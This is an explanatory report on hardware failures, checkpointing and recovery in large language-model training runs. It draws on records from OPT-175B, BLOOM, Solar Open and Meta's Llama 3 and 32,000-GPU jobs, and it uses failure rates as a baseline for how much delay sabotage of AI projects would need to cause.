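# Hardware failures and interruptions in large AI training runs as a baseline for sabotage-induced delay

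## How a hardware fault stops a training run and costs time

Developers train a large language model by running one computation on thousands of processors at once, for weeks or months. The processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). With so many parts, the largest runs have faults several times a day or even several times an hour, and in the usual setup one faulty part stops the whole computation. An interruption is any event that stops a training job, planned or not. A hardware failure is an interruption with a physical cause, such as a defective GPU, memory chip, cable or disk.

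Some strategists expect states to deter one another from building dangerously capable AI by threatening to sabotage the projects, with methods that range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers. The threat is credible only if sabotage would delay a project. Developers already lose machines every day and still finish their models, so records of these routine failures give a baseline for how much disruption sabotage would have to exceed. If faults already stop a run eight times a day, a saboteur who causes a ninth stop of the same kind adds little delay.

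### One computation on thousands of processors

A GPU cluster consists of servers, machines that usually hold eight GPUs each (many papers call them nodes or hosts). Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs in one building, with two servers per rack, 192 racks (3,072 GPUs) per pod, and eight pods. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 of these GPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes a different design, in which each host machine serves four TPUs, a rack holds 64 TPUs and their 16 hosts, and every chip contains a router that links it directly to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid.

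A large model does not fit into the memory of one GPU, so developers split it across many. For most of the Llama 3 run, Meta split each weight matrix over the eight GPUs of a server and spread the model's layers over 16 such servers. Each resulting group of 128 GPUs, called a data-parallel replica, held one full copy of the model and trained on its own share of the data. With 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 128 replicas running in parallel.

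In each training step, every replica processes its own batch of text and computes gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The replicas combine their gradients over the network and all apply the same update before the next step begins. This is called synchronous training because every processor must finish a step before any can start the next. Wang (2026) explains in *SCOUT* that a step advances no faster than its slowest required processor and stops if any required processor drops out. One straggler, a machine that still works but runs slowly, can therefore slow thousands of healthy GPUs, and one failed machine leaves them all idle.

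The healthy GPUs cannot carry on without the failed one because it held a piece of the model. Meta also divided the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, among the replicas, so a failed GPU could take with it numbers that no other GPU had. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, note that the usual communication libraries fix the list of participants at start-up and cannot change it later. After a failure, every GPU in the job therefore has to set up its connections again.

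Some faults do not stop the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a system that takes only the affected replica offline while the others go on training, and Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run that continued on fewer TPUs after a local failure. Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which a model improves by producing answers and receiving scores for them, can also continue through some faults, because many of its machines only generate answers. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that losing one of these machines does not stop the job, and that a replacement for a 32-billion-parameter model starts work after 119 seconds. A fault in the machines that update the weights still halts the training itself.

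### From the fault to resumed training

Suppose a GPU in a 10,000-GPU job develops a memory error it cannot correct, and its process crashes. Monitoring software first has to detect the failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the company's own clusters, gives a detection time of around 60 seconds when a fault leaves an error message or an exit code. Other faults leave neither, and the job hangs while thousands of GPUs wait for a data exchange that never completes. Without special monitoring, the first alarm comes when a timer runs out, which takes from about 10 minutes to an hour depending on the settings.

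After detecting a fault, engineers must still find which machine to remove, a task Wang calls localization. Synchronous training makes this hard because one stopped GPU stops all the others, and they then look alike. The first GPU to report a timeout may be healthy. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a study of two Meta clusters, gives the example of a GPU that times out because another got stuck loading data and never joined the exchange. An engineer who trusts the timeout report replaces the wrong machine or looks for a network fault that does not exist.

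Wan and colleagues report that faults with a clear error message took 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Harder cases took far longer, including one hang that took more than an hour and a half to diagnose manually. In a case of silent data corruption, a hardware fault that produces wrong numbers without raising an error, they needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. When ByteDance's software cannot quickly single out a faulty machine, it removes the whole group of suspects, most of them healthy, and resumes training on the rest.

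The next step is failover, which means replacing the faulty machines, restarting the job and loading saved data. The slow way to find a replacement is to return all the GPUs to the scheduler and request a complete new set, which Salpekar and colleagues found could take up to five minutes. Many developers therefore keep warm standbys, spare servers that have already passed their health checks and can take over immediately. Some failures need no replacement. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, retrying resolved 22.7 percent of failures, typically after a passing fault such as a network link that briefly dropped out.

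Whichever machines the job restarts on, its software has to rebuild what *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls process state and model state. Process state consists of the running program's network connections, memory buffers and other resources. Model state is the weights and optimizer state, which the software loads from a checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume. Even then, the job takes time to return to full speed. Salpekar and colleagues measured ordinary steps of about 20 seconds on their largest jobs, but the first step after a restart could last several minutes while the software compiled code and fetched data.

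Training is now running again from the last checkpoint, but the GPUs have to repeat everything they computed between that checkpoint and the fault. This can take longer than the rest of the recovery. In a test on 64 GPUs with a prepared spare machine and checkpoints in fast memory, Kim and colleagues measured a recovery of 88 seconds, 53 of them spent repeating lost work. On jobs of about 10,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues often saw failover take more than 10 minutes, including the repeated work.

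### Checkpoints and the average loss

The amount of work a fault destroys depends on how often the job saves a checkpoint of its state. The research institute Epoch AI points out in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* that a fault is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. Kokolis and colleagues found that hourly checkpoints were typical for the larger jobs on Meta's research clusters, which puts the average loss for those jobs at half an hour.

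More frequent checkpoints would reduce that loss, but writing them also takes training time, even if nothing ever breaks. In the Llama 3 run, each GPU saved up to 4 gigabytes, and the simultaneous writes briefly saturated the storage network. The length of the pause depends heavily on the software. Wan and colleagues compared methods on jobs of roughly 2,000 to 16,000 GPUs. A conventional method, which stops training until the copy is complete, paused it for 7 to 13 seconds per checkpoint. Their own method, which copies data while the GPUs keep computing, paused it for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. A 13-second pause every 30 minutes takes only 0.7 percent of the time, but the conventional method cut training speed by more than half when it saved a checkpoint at every step. The best interval depends on the length of the pause and the frequency of failures.

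An invented example shows how the pieces add up. A job writes a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart, counted from the fault to the moment training resumes. A fault immediately after a checkpoint costs little more than the 10-minute restart. A fault just before the next checkpoint costs almost 40 minutes, because the job also has to repeat nearly half an hour of work. The average is

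30 / 2 + 10 = 25 minutes per interruption.

If the faulty machine is hard to find and the search adds 90 minutes, about as long as ByteDance's manual diagnosis of the hang, the average loss rises to 115 minutes. That is more than four times the loss from an ordinary interruption, and more frequent checkpoints would barely reduce it.

### Two measures: MTTF and effective training time

Engineers measure how often a job fails by its mean time to failure (MTTF), the running time divided by the number of failures. A job that runs for 1,000 hours and fails 100 times has an MTTF of 10 hours. MTTF falls as a job grows, because a fault in any added part can stop the whole job. Epoch AI estimates from Meta's data that a run suffers one failure per 50,000 hours of GPU operation. At that rate, the MTTF would be almost six years for a job on one GPU and half an hour for a job on 100,000 GPUs.

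The usual measure of time lost to failures is effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. Kokolis and colleagues call it the effective training time ratio (ETTR) and count repeating lost work, restarting and writing checkpoints as unproductive. They also count the time a job spends queuing for machines, which matters on a cluster that many teams share and much less on one reserved for a single run. Google reports a similar measure called goodput. Because companies define useful training differently, a difference of a percentage point or two between their figures means little.

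In the invented example, the job fails once every 10 hours of elapsed time, and each checkpoint pauses it for 6 seconds. Over 10 hours, it loses 25 minutes to the failure and 2 minutes to its 20 checkpoints. That is 27 of 600 minutes, so effective training time is 95.5 percent of elapsed time. If the job failed every hour, the share would fall to about 58 percent. Kokolis and colleagues derive a general formula for the expected share from the failure rate, the restart time and the checkpoint interval.

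### Elapsed time, GPU-hours and delay

The 25 minutes in the example are wall-clock time. The loss can also be measured in GPU-hours, by multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours they spend idle or repeating work. For a job with 8,000 GPUs, 25 minutes comes to about 3,300 GPU-hours. GPU-hours roughly measure the money lost, since the developer pays for the GPUs whether or not they make progress.

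The GPU-hours lost to a fault are not always proportional to the delay. Suppose that the 8,000 GPUs form eight replicas of 1,000, and that a fault takes one replica offline for 25 minutes while the other seven keep training. The job loses about 420 GPU-hours but never stops, and all eight replicas together can make up the loss in roughly three minutes of extra running. Warm standbys use up GPU-hours every day by standing idle, but they shorten each interruption.

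The third quantity, delay to the finished model, is the one that matters for deterrence. With one interruption every 10 hours, a job that takes 60 days of wall-clock time has 144 interruptions, which together take up 60 hours, or two and a half days. A developer who knows the failure rate has already allowed for those days in the schedule, so only losses beyond the allowance can push back the finishing date. Even those losses need not delay the model by their full length, because the developer can add machines or end training slightly early, and the finished model may have to wait for testing before release anyway.

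## Logbooks and reports from openly documented runs

Most developers publish little about what goes wrong during training, but a few teams have released the notes their engineers kept during a run, or a detailed report written afterwards. The runs are small by current standards. The largest discussed here used 992 GPUs, compared with 16,384 for Llama 3. The records are useful because they detail what caused problems and how much human work each stop required. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public logbooks, recommends them for learning how to handle unstable training and choose good settings. Readers have to piece together the hours lost, because engineers did not keep the logbooks as failure statistics.

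### OPT-175B: two months of repairs

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs between November 2021 and January 2022. According to *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta released its full day-to-day logbook so that other researchers could see how much computing power and human effort the model required. The hardware and recovery software are now several generations old, but few developers have been as open since.

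In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 servers over two months. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers to find the faulty ones, removed those and resumed from the last checkpoint. They also estimate 70 or more automatic restarts, based on the difference between the number of servers replaced and the number of manual restarts. This assumes about one server per restart, so there were fewer automatic restarts if some manual restarts removed several servers at once.

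Taken at face value, the two figures add up to about 105 restarts, or one every 13 hours. If each server had the usual eight GPUs, the job ran on 124 servers at a time, and the team replaced almost that many in two months.

The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote several logbook entries, including "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "We need to swap out 68." A node is a server, and 12.52a appears to be the label of a relaunch. Another entry notes that someone had replaced two servers through the cloud provider's control page. Engineers spent much of the day watching the model's error curve and the state of the machines. They had to decide whether to pause the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, replace a server or lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. They were also under pressure because idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

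### How much time OPT-175B lost

Estimates of the time lost on this run differ widely. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, puts the ideal training time at about 25 days and the actual time at about 57, and concludes that handling failures wasted 56 percent of the total. *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, cites the same logbook for a loss of 18 of 54 days, or 33 percent.

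The ideal time is the total number of arithmetic operations divided by the speed of all the GPUs together. Zhang and colleagues give a speed of up to 147 trillion operations per second per GPU and a training schedule of 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The survey does not show its calculation, but a standard rule of thumb, 6 operations per parameter per token, reproduces its result:

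6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

3.15 × 10²³ / (992 × 147 × 10¹²) = 2.16 million seconds = 25 days.

This rule probably leaves out some of the GPUs' work. To compute gradients, a GPU needs intermediate results from its first pass through the model. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and compute them again. That raises the count to about 8 operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10²³ in total. Meta's own total for OPT-175B is 4.3 × 10²³, which suggests that Meta counted the repeated work. At the same speed, that many operations would take 34 days.

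The elapsed time is also uncertain. Training ran from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, a span of 63 calendar days, but Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, gives 56. The extra week may have been spent on run 11, an earlier full-scale attempt that the team abandoned in favor of the series that produced the model.

| Estimate | Productive days | Elapsed days | Share not productive |
|---|---|---|---|
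| *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | 25 | 57 | 56% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 36 | 54 | 33% |
| Recalculated from Meta's total, shorter period | 34 | 56 | 39% |
| Recalculated from Meta's total, longer period | 34 | 63 | 46% |

The recalculated shares probably still overstate lost time somewhat, because they are based on the team's best speed, 147 trillion operations per second. If the average speed was 10 percent lower, the run needed 38 productive days, and four days of the apparent loss were due to slower training.

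Some of the remaining loss had causes other than hardware. The run suffered from loss divergence, in which the model's error climbs when it should fall. The team responded by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, which threw away work that healthy GPUs had completed. Zhang and colleagues also describe experiments during the run. They tried a simpler training algorithm and switched back when progress stalled, and they moved to a newer version of the training software.

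The number format may explain part of the trouble. OPT-175B used FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold values above about 65,000, so large intermediate results overflow. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes a 104-billion-parameter model that failed after months of work in the same format. The team switched to BF16, which has a far wider range, for its next model and had a relatively smooth run.

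Zhang and colleagues do not divide the lost time among these causes, but their restart count allows a rough check. For hardware failures alone to explain the 22-day gap between 34 and 56 days, the 105 restarts would have had to take an average of five hours each. If the average was two hours, an invented but plausible figure, hardware accounted for about nine days and the rest had other causes. The survey's 56 percent is therefore a poor baseline for sabotage. The survey overstates the total loss and attributes all of it to failures, when some of it came from the team's own choices about how to train the model.

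### BLOOM: spare servers and software faults

BLOOM had far less trouble with its hardware. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-access multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, almost the same size as OPT-175B. The BigScience Workshop, a research collaboration that Hugging Face helped lead, trained it from March to July 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The job used 384 A100 GPUs in 48 servers, with another four servers (32 GPUs) as spares.

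Hugging Face reports one or two GPU failures a week. The job saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure erased an hour and a half of work on average. This added up to 1.5 to 3 hours a week, or 1 to 2 percent of the time, plus the time spent restarting.

The loss stayed this small because the run had spare servers, which added about 8 percent to its GPU count. When a GPU failed, the job restarted on a spare server while the supercomputer's staff replaced the faulty part. Without spares, one broken GPU would have left the other 383 idle until a technician repaired it. If each repair had taken a day, again an invented figure, the run would have lost one or two days a week.

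At two failures a week, four spare servers would last two weeks even if nobody repaired anything. To leave the run short of servers, a saboteur who only broke GPUs would have had to disable five before the staff could return any of them to service. Until then, each attack would have caused one restart and some repeated work, as an ordinary failure did.

BLOOM's training stopped several times for 5 to 10 hours, sometimes because the disks were full and sometimes because of a deadlock in PyTorch, the framework the training code ran on. In a deadlock, parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. Each of these stops lost as much time as the repeated work from three to seven GPU crashes. Switching to spare servers would not have helped, because every server ran the same software and depended on the same storage. This suggests that a saboteur could cause as much delay with one fault in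 something all the servers share as by breaking several GPUs, at least until the engineers understand the fault.

The run took modest human effort because the team had automated most of its recovery from hardware crashes. Usually one person watched the run. The engineers lived in Europe and on the west coast of Canada, so their waking hours covered most of the day and nobody had to carry a pager. Slurm, the program that assigns jobs to machines, caused an unexpected problem because it let only the person who had started a job control it. If that person was away, colleagues could not stop a faulty run. The team built a workaround that let others stop the process, which was enough in about 90 percent of cases.

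BLOOM finished within its planned time despite the stoppages. According to Hugging Face, the team had expected downtime and chose the model size and amount of training data accordingly. Hugging Face does not say how much downtime the team allowed for. Readers can't work it out from the reported total of roughly one million GPU-hours, because 384 GPUs over three and a half months add up to about that many hours whether or not they were doing useful work.

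### A 504-GPU cluster in 2025

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), from South Korea, is a more recent and more precise record. It analyzes the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The job used 60 of the servers and left three as spares. Five organizations ran the cluster together, including Upstage, which developed the model, and Lablup, which supplied the software that scheduled and restarted the jobs. The paper combines 73 days of operating logs with 55 days of hardware measurements taken every 30 seconds.

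Even with such detailed data, the number of failures depends on what one counts. In the 55 days, Lablup recorded 17 hardware failure events, including five faults in the links between GPUs and two GPUs that dropped out of their servers. When it counted each affected server separately, it found 21 failures in 14 periods of downtime: 13 GPU hardware failures, four servers that had slowed down, and four failures with no known cause. The training software recorded 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours, but operators had ordered some of those stops. Comparing two runs can easily mislead if one developer counts broken parts and the other counts stopped jobs.

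Error codes identified both the faulty server and the time of the fault in only 10 of the 21 cases. Some servers failed repeatedly, so a repair or reset evidently did not always remove the defect. One server failed on October 20, November 9 and November 29, and another failed twice in one day, each time within an hour of the start of a session.

Each termination destroyed 0.98 hours of work on average, for a total of 22.6 hours, or 1.7 percent of training time. The average loss is roughly what one would expect from checkpoints about two and a quarter hours apart. Loading the checkpoint and training data took another 31 minutes in the median case.

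Resuming training took longer than either. When operators handled the recovery, the median downtime was 3.3 hours, and one recovery took 53 hours. Lablup attributes the wide range to failures at night and on weekends, when staff could not respond immediately. In the four cases where automatic retries restored training, the median was 1.9 hours. Four cases are too few to show how much time automatic retries save, and the retries may have worked mainly on the easier faults.

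Lablup's automatic retries restored training in 4 of 61 attempts, a lower rate than the 13 of 104 for manual restarts. Lablup reports that automatic retries succeeded 2.7 times as often as manual restarts, but it counted the two differently. It counted each manual attempt separately, while a sequence of automatic retries counted as one success if any attempt in it reached training, which happened in 4 of 12 sequences. The automatic system kept retrying even when a restart could not solve the problem, and in one sequence it failed 30 times in a row. Most of the unsuccessful sequences had software or network causes. The system's main advantage was that it retried about every 11 minutes, at any hour, without waiting for a person.

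Two of the four successful automatic recoveries still took 3.25 and 9.65 hours, mainly because nobody had renewed the GPU software licenses after technicians replaced hardware. The affected servers could not rejoin the cluster, and the job could not start with fewer than 60 servers. The operators later switched to licenses that could move between machines.

The three spares were also sometimes unavailable, because operators who suspected that a server was slow often kept it out of the main job by giving it a small task of its own. Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. With three suspect machines set aside, the cluster had only the 60 servers it needed, and the next failure could stop training until someone repaired a machine or put a suspect one back to work. BLOOM had one spare for every 12 working servers, while this cluster had one for every 20.

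### Why the rates do not carry over to larger runs

The failure counts are too small to scale a small run's failure rate to a larger number of GPUs with any precision. If interruptions occur at random, 23 in 1,294 hours are compatible with a true MTTF of about 38 to 89 hours. Differences between the runs also add uncertainty. OPT-175B had about 105 hardware restarts in two months, while BLOOM, with nearly 40 percent as many GPUs of the same type, had perhaps 15 to 30 GPU failures in three and a half months. The number of GPUs explains only part of that gap. The rest may reflect the condition of the machines, the cloud provider's network or what each team chose to count.

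Larger jobs also fail in ways that smaller ones don't. Before BLOOM's training began, the team's software froze on 48 servers, although it had worked on fewer. On the Korean cluster, tests with two to four servers went well, but a job with 60 servers took more than eight hours to load its data before training could start. Each server's traffic looked normal, but together the servers sent so many small requests that they overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. Engineers from several of the organizations had to compare their measurements to find the cause, and their changes cut the loading time to less than eight minutes. Neither problem could have been predicted from the failure rate of individual GPUs, so estimates for jobs with tens of thousands of GPUs have to start from records of jobs that large.

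## Meta's failure counts for Llama 3 and a later 32,000-GPU run

Meta has published failure counts for two training jobs far larger than the ones with public logbooks. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and a later job ran on about 32,000 GPUs. Each list covers several hundred interruptions, so chance affects the rates much less than in smaller runs. Comparing the two lists also shows which kinds of failure Meta reduced.

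### Llama 3: 466 interruptions in 54 days

During a 54-day period of Llama 3's training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for changes to the configuration or training data. The other 419 were unexpected. Effective training time was still above 90 percent, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times because automated systems handled the other interruptions.

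The planned interruptions result from how Meta maintains its GPU clusters. Meta (2024) describes "maintenance trains", in which staff take a small group of servers out of production, install all pending upgrades, return the servers and move on to the next group. Larger groups mean fewer interruptions for the jobs but more idle machines. During the Llama 3 run, automated maintenance caused at least one interruption a day. That would be at least 54 in 54 days, slightly more than the 47 planned interruptions Meta counted, so it may have included some of this work in the 32 unexpected interruptions it labeled host maintenance.

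Meta sorted the 419 unexpected interruptions into 18 causes. The table combines the smaller ones and recalculates each share from the counts.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
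| Other server hardware | 21 | 5.0% |
| Unexplained timeouts and other | 9 | 2.1% |

High-bandwidth memory sits next to the GPU's processor in the same package and holds the model's weights during training. The other GPU faults include errors in the small, fast memory inside the chip and six cases of silent data corruption.

Per chip, faults were more than 30 times as common in GPUs as in the ordinary processors (CPUs) beside them. Each server had eight GPUs and two CPUs, for a total of 4,096 CPUs, and only two interruptions came from a faulty CPU.

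### The misprinted GPU share

Meta printed a different share for the most common cause. It gives the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 / 419 is 35.3 percent. A share of 30.1 percent would mean 126 interruptions. Meta's figure for all GPU problems together, 58.7 percent, also fits the lower number:

(126 + 72 + 48) / 419 = 58.7 percent

(148 + 72 + 48) / 419 = 64.0 percent.

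The count of 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs is probably correct, because the 18 causes add up to 419 only with that figure. The printed percentages add up to about 95%. Perhaps Meta assigned another 22 interruptions to faulty GPUs late and did not update the percentages.

Other sources have repeated the misprint. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported 148 interruptions and 30.1 percent in the same sentence, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, still cites the lower share. Faulty GPUs are the largest cause on either figure, but the misprint makes Meta's later progress against these faults look smaller than it was.

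### What each interruption cost Llama 3

Meta did not publish the length of the interruptions, but the effective training time sets a limit on their average cost. If the run lost 10 percent of the 54 days, and interruptions caused all of that loss, then

0.10 × 54 days = 5.4 days = 7,776 minutes

7,776 / 466 = 16.7 minutes per interruption.

The true average was lower, since effective training time was above 90 percent. Even if the planned stops had taken no time, the unexpected ones would have averaged less than 19 minutes. A few stops could still have been very long. For example, if the three that needed manual work had taken ten hours each (a hypothetical figure), the other 463 would have averaged less than 13 minutes.

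Epoch AI has modeled the same run and calculates that saving a checkpoint took about 2.4 seconds and that the best interval between checkpoints was about four minutes. At that interval, the run would have lost 2.1 percent of its time, half to writing checkpoints and half to repeating lost work. This excludes the restart itself. Epoch AI separately gives a rough estimate of five minutes for reloading the saved state from storage. Adding five minutes for each of the 419 unexpected interruptions brings the total loss to just under 5 percent, or about nine minutes per interruption. Nine minutes is only a plausible figure below the 17-minute limit, because Meta did not report how often it saved checkpoints and a restart involves more than reloading data.

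### A job with twice as many GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues report on a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. They do not name the model, but it may have been Llama 4 Behemoth. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters and trained on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model of about that size when they describe a fault in this job.

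They give the failure rate as 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. This measure, the number of interruptions divided by servers times days and multiplied by 1,000, allows a comparison of jobs of different sizes. For Llama 3, with eight GPUs per server, it comes to

419 / (2,048 servers × 54 days) × 1,000 = 3.8.

The calculation assumes that all 16,384 GPUs ran for the whole period. If Meta used fewer for part of it, the true rate was higher. On the same measure, BLOOM's one or two GPU failures a week give a rate between 3 and 6, and the 23 terminations Lablup recorded give about 7. The servers in Meta's two jobs did not fail more often than those in these smaller runs, even though Meta's jobs were many times larger.

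The lower rate offset most of the effect of doubling the job. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 4,000 servers is interrupted 9.2 times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. Llama 3 had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. At Llama 3's failure rate, the larger job would have stopped every 1.6 hours.

Effective training time also improved, to between 95 and 97 percent. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the remaining 3 to 5 percent to recovery from checkpoints. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the job lost between 43 and 72 minutes a day:

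43 / 9.2 = 4.7 minutes per interruption

72 / 9.2 = 7.8 minutes per interruption.

An ordinary interruption therefore delayed this job by roughly 5 to 8 minutes. A saboteur who could only cause more interruptions of the same kind would need about 180 to 300 of them to delay the model by one day.

Fast diagnosis helps limit the time lost to failures. Every 5 to 20 seconds, Meta's software collects records from the library that GPUs use to exchange data. If the job hangs, the software first finds the exchanges that are blocking everything else, then finds the GPUs that never joined them or joined and made no progress. The full analysis takes less than five seconds, even on a job with 32,000 GPUs.

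To test the software, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in dozens of jobs. The software identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of cases and included it on a short list of suspects in the rest. These jobs had only hundreds of GPUs each, and the test covered faults that the engineers knew how to produce. An attacker might choose a fault that is harder to trace.

Failures caused little delay at 32,000 GPUs, but the delay might not stay small at 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, and they tested a different recovery method on 98,000 GPUs.

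### How the causes changed

The list for the larger job contains 678 unexpected interruptions. The table's two right-hand columns give the counts for both jobs as rates per 1,000 server-days.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share | Rate, 32,000-GPU job | Rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% | 0.41 | not listed |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
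| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Network switch or cable | 36 | 5.3% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| All other causes | 164 | 24.2% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Total | 678 | 100% | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Faulty GPUs were the most common cause of failure in the Llama 3 run but only the fourth most common in the later job. The rate of GPU faults fell by a factor of eight, which accounts for almost four fifths of the drop in the total rate. High-bandwidth memory became the top cause without any rise in its own rate per server, because the faults that used to outnumber it had become rare.

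Some of the apparent improvement may come from a change of labels. The later list has a category for devices on PCIe, the connection between a server's main processors and its GPUs, drives and network cards. Salpekar and colleagues put GPUs that reported various data errors in this category, but Meta may have counted some faults of this kind as faulty GPUs in 2024. Even if every PCIe interruption in the later job were counted as a faulty GPU, the combined rate would be 0.58, less than half of Llama 3's 1.34.

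Salpekar and colleagues attribute the decline to work on specific failure modes and to aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. They do not list the failure modes, but other Meta publications describe some of the measures. In *Resilient AI*, Meta vice president Dan Rabinovitsj describes "pre-flight" checks that run before a job starts. The company's software confirms that each server detects all its GPUs, resets or replaces faulty devices, tests communication between servers and runs a short piece of training with a known result. A weak GPU can fail during these checks instead of stopping the job later. Rabinovitsj also outlines a scoring system that would use each server's repair history and manufacturing batch to keep low-scoring servers out of the largest jobs.

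The hardware's age probably helped too. In a post on training large language models, Meta (2024) lists GPUs losing their PCIe connection to the server among its most frequent failures. These failures occur mostly early in a server's life, and network cable failures follow a similar pattern. A developer that reuses its cluster for a second large run can expect fewer of both, even if it changes nothing.

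Memory errors may be harder to eliminate. Kim and colleagues cite a production study that found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as common per GPU on H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory as on older A100s with 40 gigabytes. The H100s had only 2.4 times as much memory, so if errors rise in proportion to capacity, the added memory does not fully explain the difference.

These errors do not always require new hardware. Kim and colleagues explain that recent GPUs can confine an error to the process that hit it, so that process crashes but the GPU can run a replacement process without a reset. Meta tracks memory chips that fail repeatedly and returns them to the manufacturer once their error rate exceeds a threshold.

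### A firmware bug shared by many drives

PCIe devices went from causing a negligible number of interruptions to being the second most common cause. Salpekar and colleagues attribute this to the GPU errors and to a firmware bug in the servers' solid-state drives (SSDs). The bug switched drives to read-only mode, so servers could no longer save data to them. Salpekar and colleagues do not say how many of the 122 PCIe interruptions the bug caused, and they list 30 other interruptions under SSDs.

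A worn-out part usually fails alone, but a firmware bug is present in every drive that runs the same version. In this job, the drives apparently failed a few at a time, and each failure was an ordinary interruption. Meta's software detected and removed the affected servers, and the job kept its high effective training time.

The result would have been different if many drives had failed together. If the bug had disabled a hypothetical 5 percent of the 4,000 servers at once, the job would have needed 200 replacements immediately, as many as ordinary interruptions would affect in about three weeks. With fewer spares, it would have had to wait for repairs or continue on fewer servers. A saboteur who exploits a shared fault therefore needs it to disable many machines before engineers can react.

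Meta's maintenance practices offer some protection. The company introduces upgrades in phases, automatically rolls back those that fail, and halts a maintenance train when spare machines run out. These measures work best against faults that appear soon after installation, because a defect that stays dormant for months could reach every server before it causes a failure.

Meta also allows only some of its software to differ between servers. During a gradual upgrade, servers in the same job can run different versions of low-level components such as firmware, which may take hours to install. The job's own software, including Nvidia's programming library for GPUs, has to be the same on every server. A fault in that software could stop all the servers at once, although engineers can restart it much faster than they can reinstall firmware.

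### Limits of the two records

Both records come from Meta, which designs its own servers and employs many specialists in hardware faults. Other developers may have worse machines or slower repairs. Meta's hardware was also unusual in ways that could have raised the Llama 3 failure count. The company modified its existing H100 server design to increase the GPUs' power limit to 700 watts and use a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory, but kept air cooling because it had no time to change the cooling system.

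The Llama 3 rate also may not be typical of the H100. Epoch AI treats it as the rate for GPUs past their break-in period and uses it to project failures in much larger clusters. Rabinovitsj, however, describes Meta as an early adopter that saw more early failures. The later job's rate supports his account, as it works out at one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, compared with one per 51,000 for Llama 3. A projection based on Llama 3 could therefore overestimate failures in a mature cluster but be about right for a new one.

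Meta defined the categories itself and has not applied them consistently. Its original report attributes about 78 percent of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A post on hardware reliability (Meta, 2025) puts the hardware share of interruptions in the company's Llama 3 work at over 66 percent, and Rabinovitsj gives 55.4 percent without saying which faults that includes. In the original counts, all hardware categories and host maintenance together make up 85 percent.

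The larger job has the same problem. Salpekar and colleagues also put its hardware share at 78 percent, but the entries that name a physical part or a data error add up to only 65 percent. The total gets close to 78 only if it includes host maintenance and some of the reboots, system crashes or timeouts, any of which could have a software cause.

Comparisons with other companies are harder still, because each company's monitoring detects different faults. Lablup relied mainly on error codes that the GPU driver records, so its analysis omits faulty network cards and cables, which produce no such codes. Neither of Meta's lists has a separate category for the links between GPUs inside a server, the component that failed most often on Lablup's cluster.

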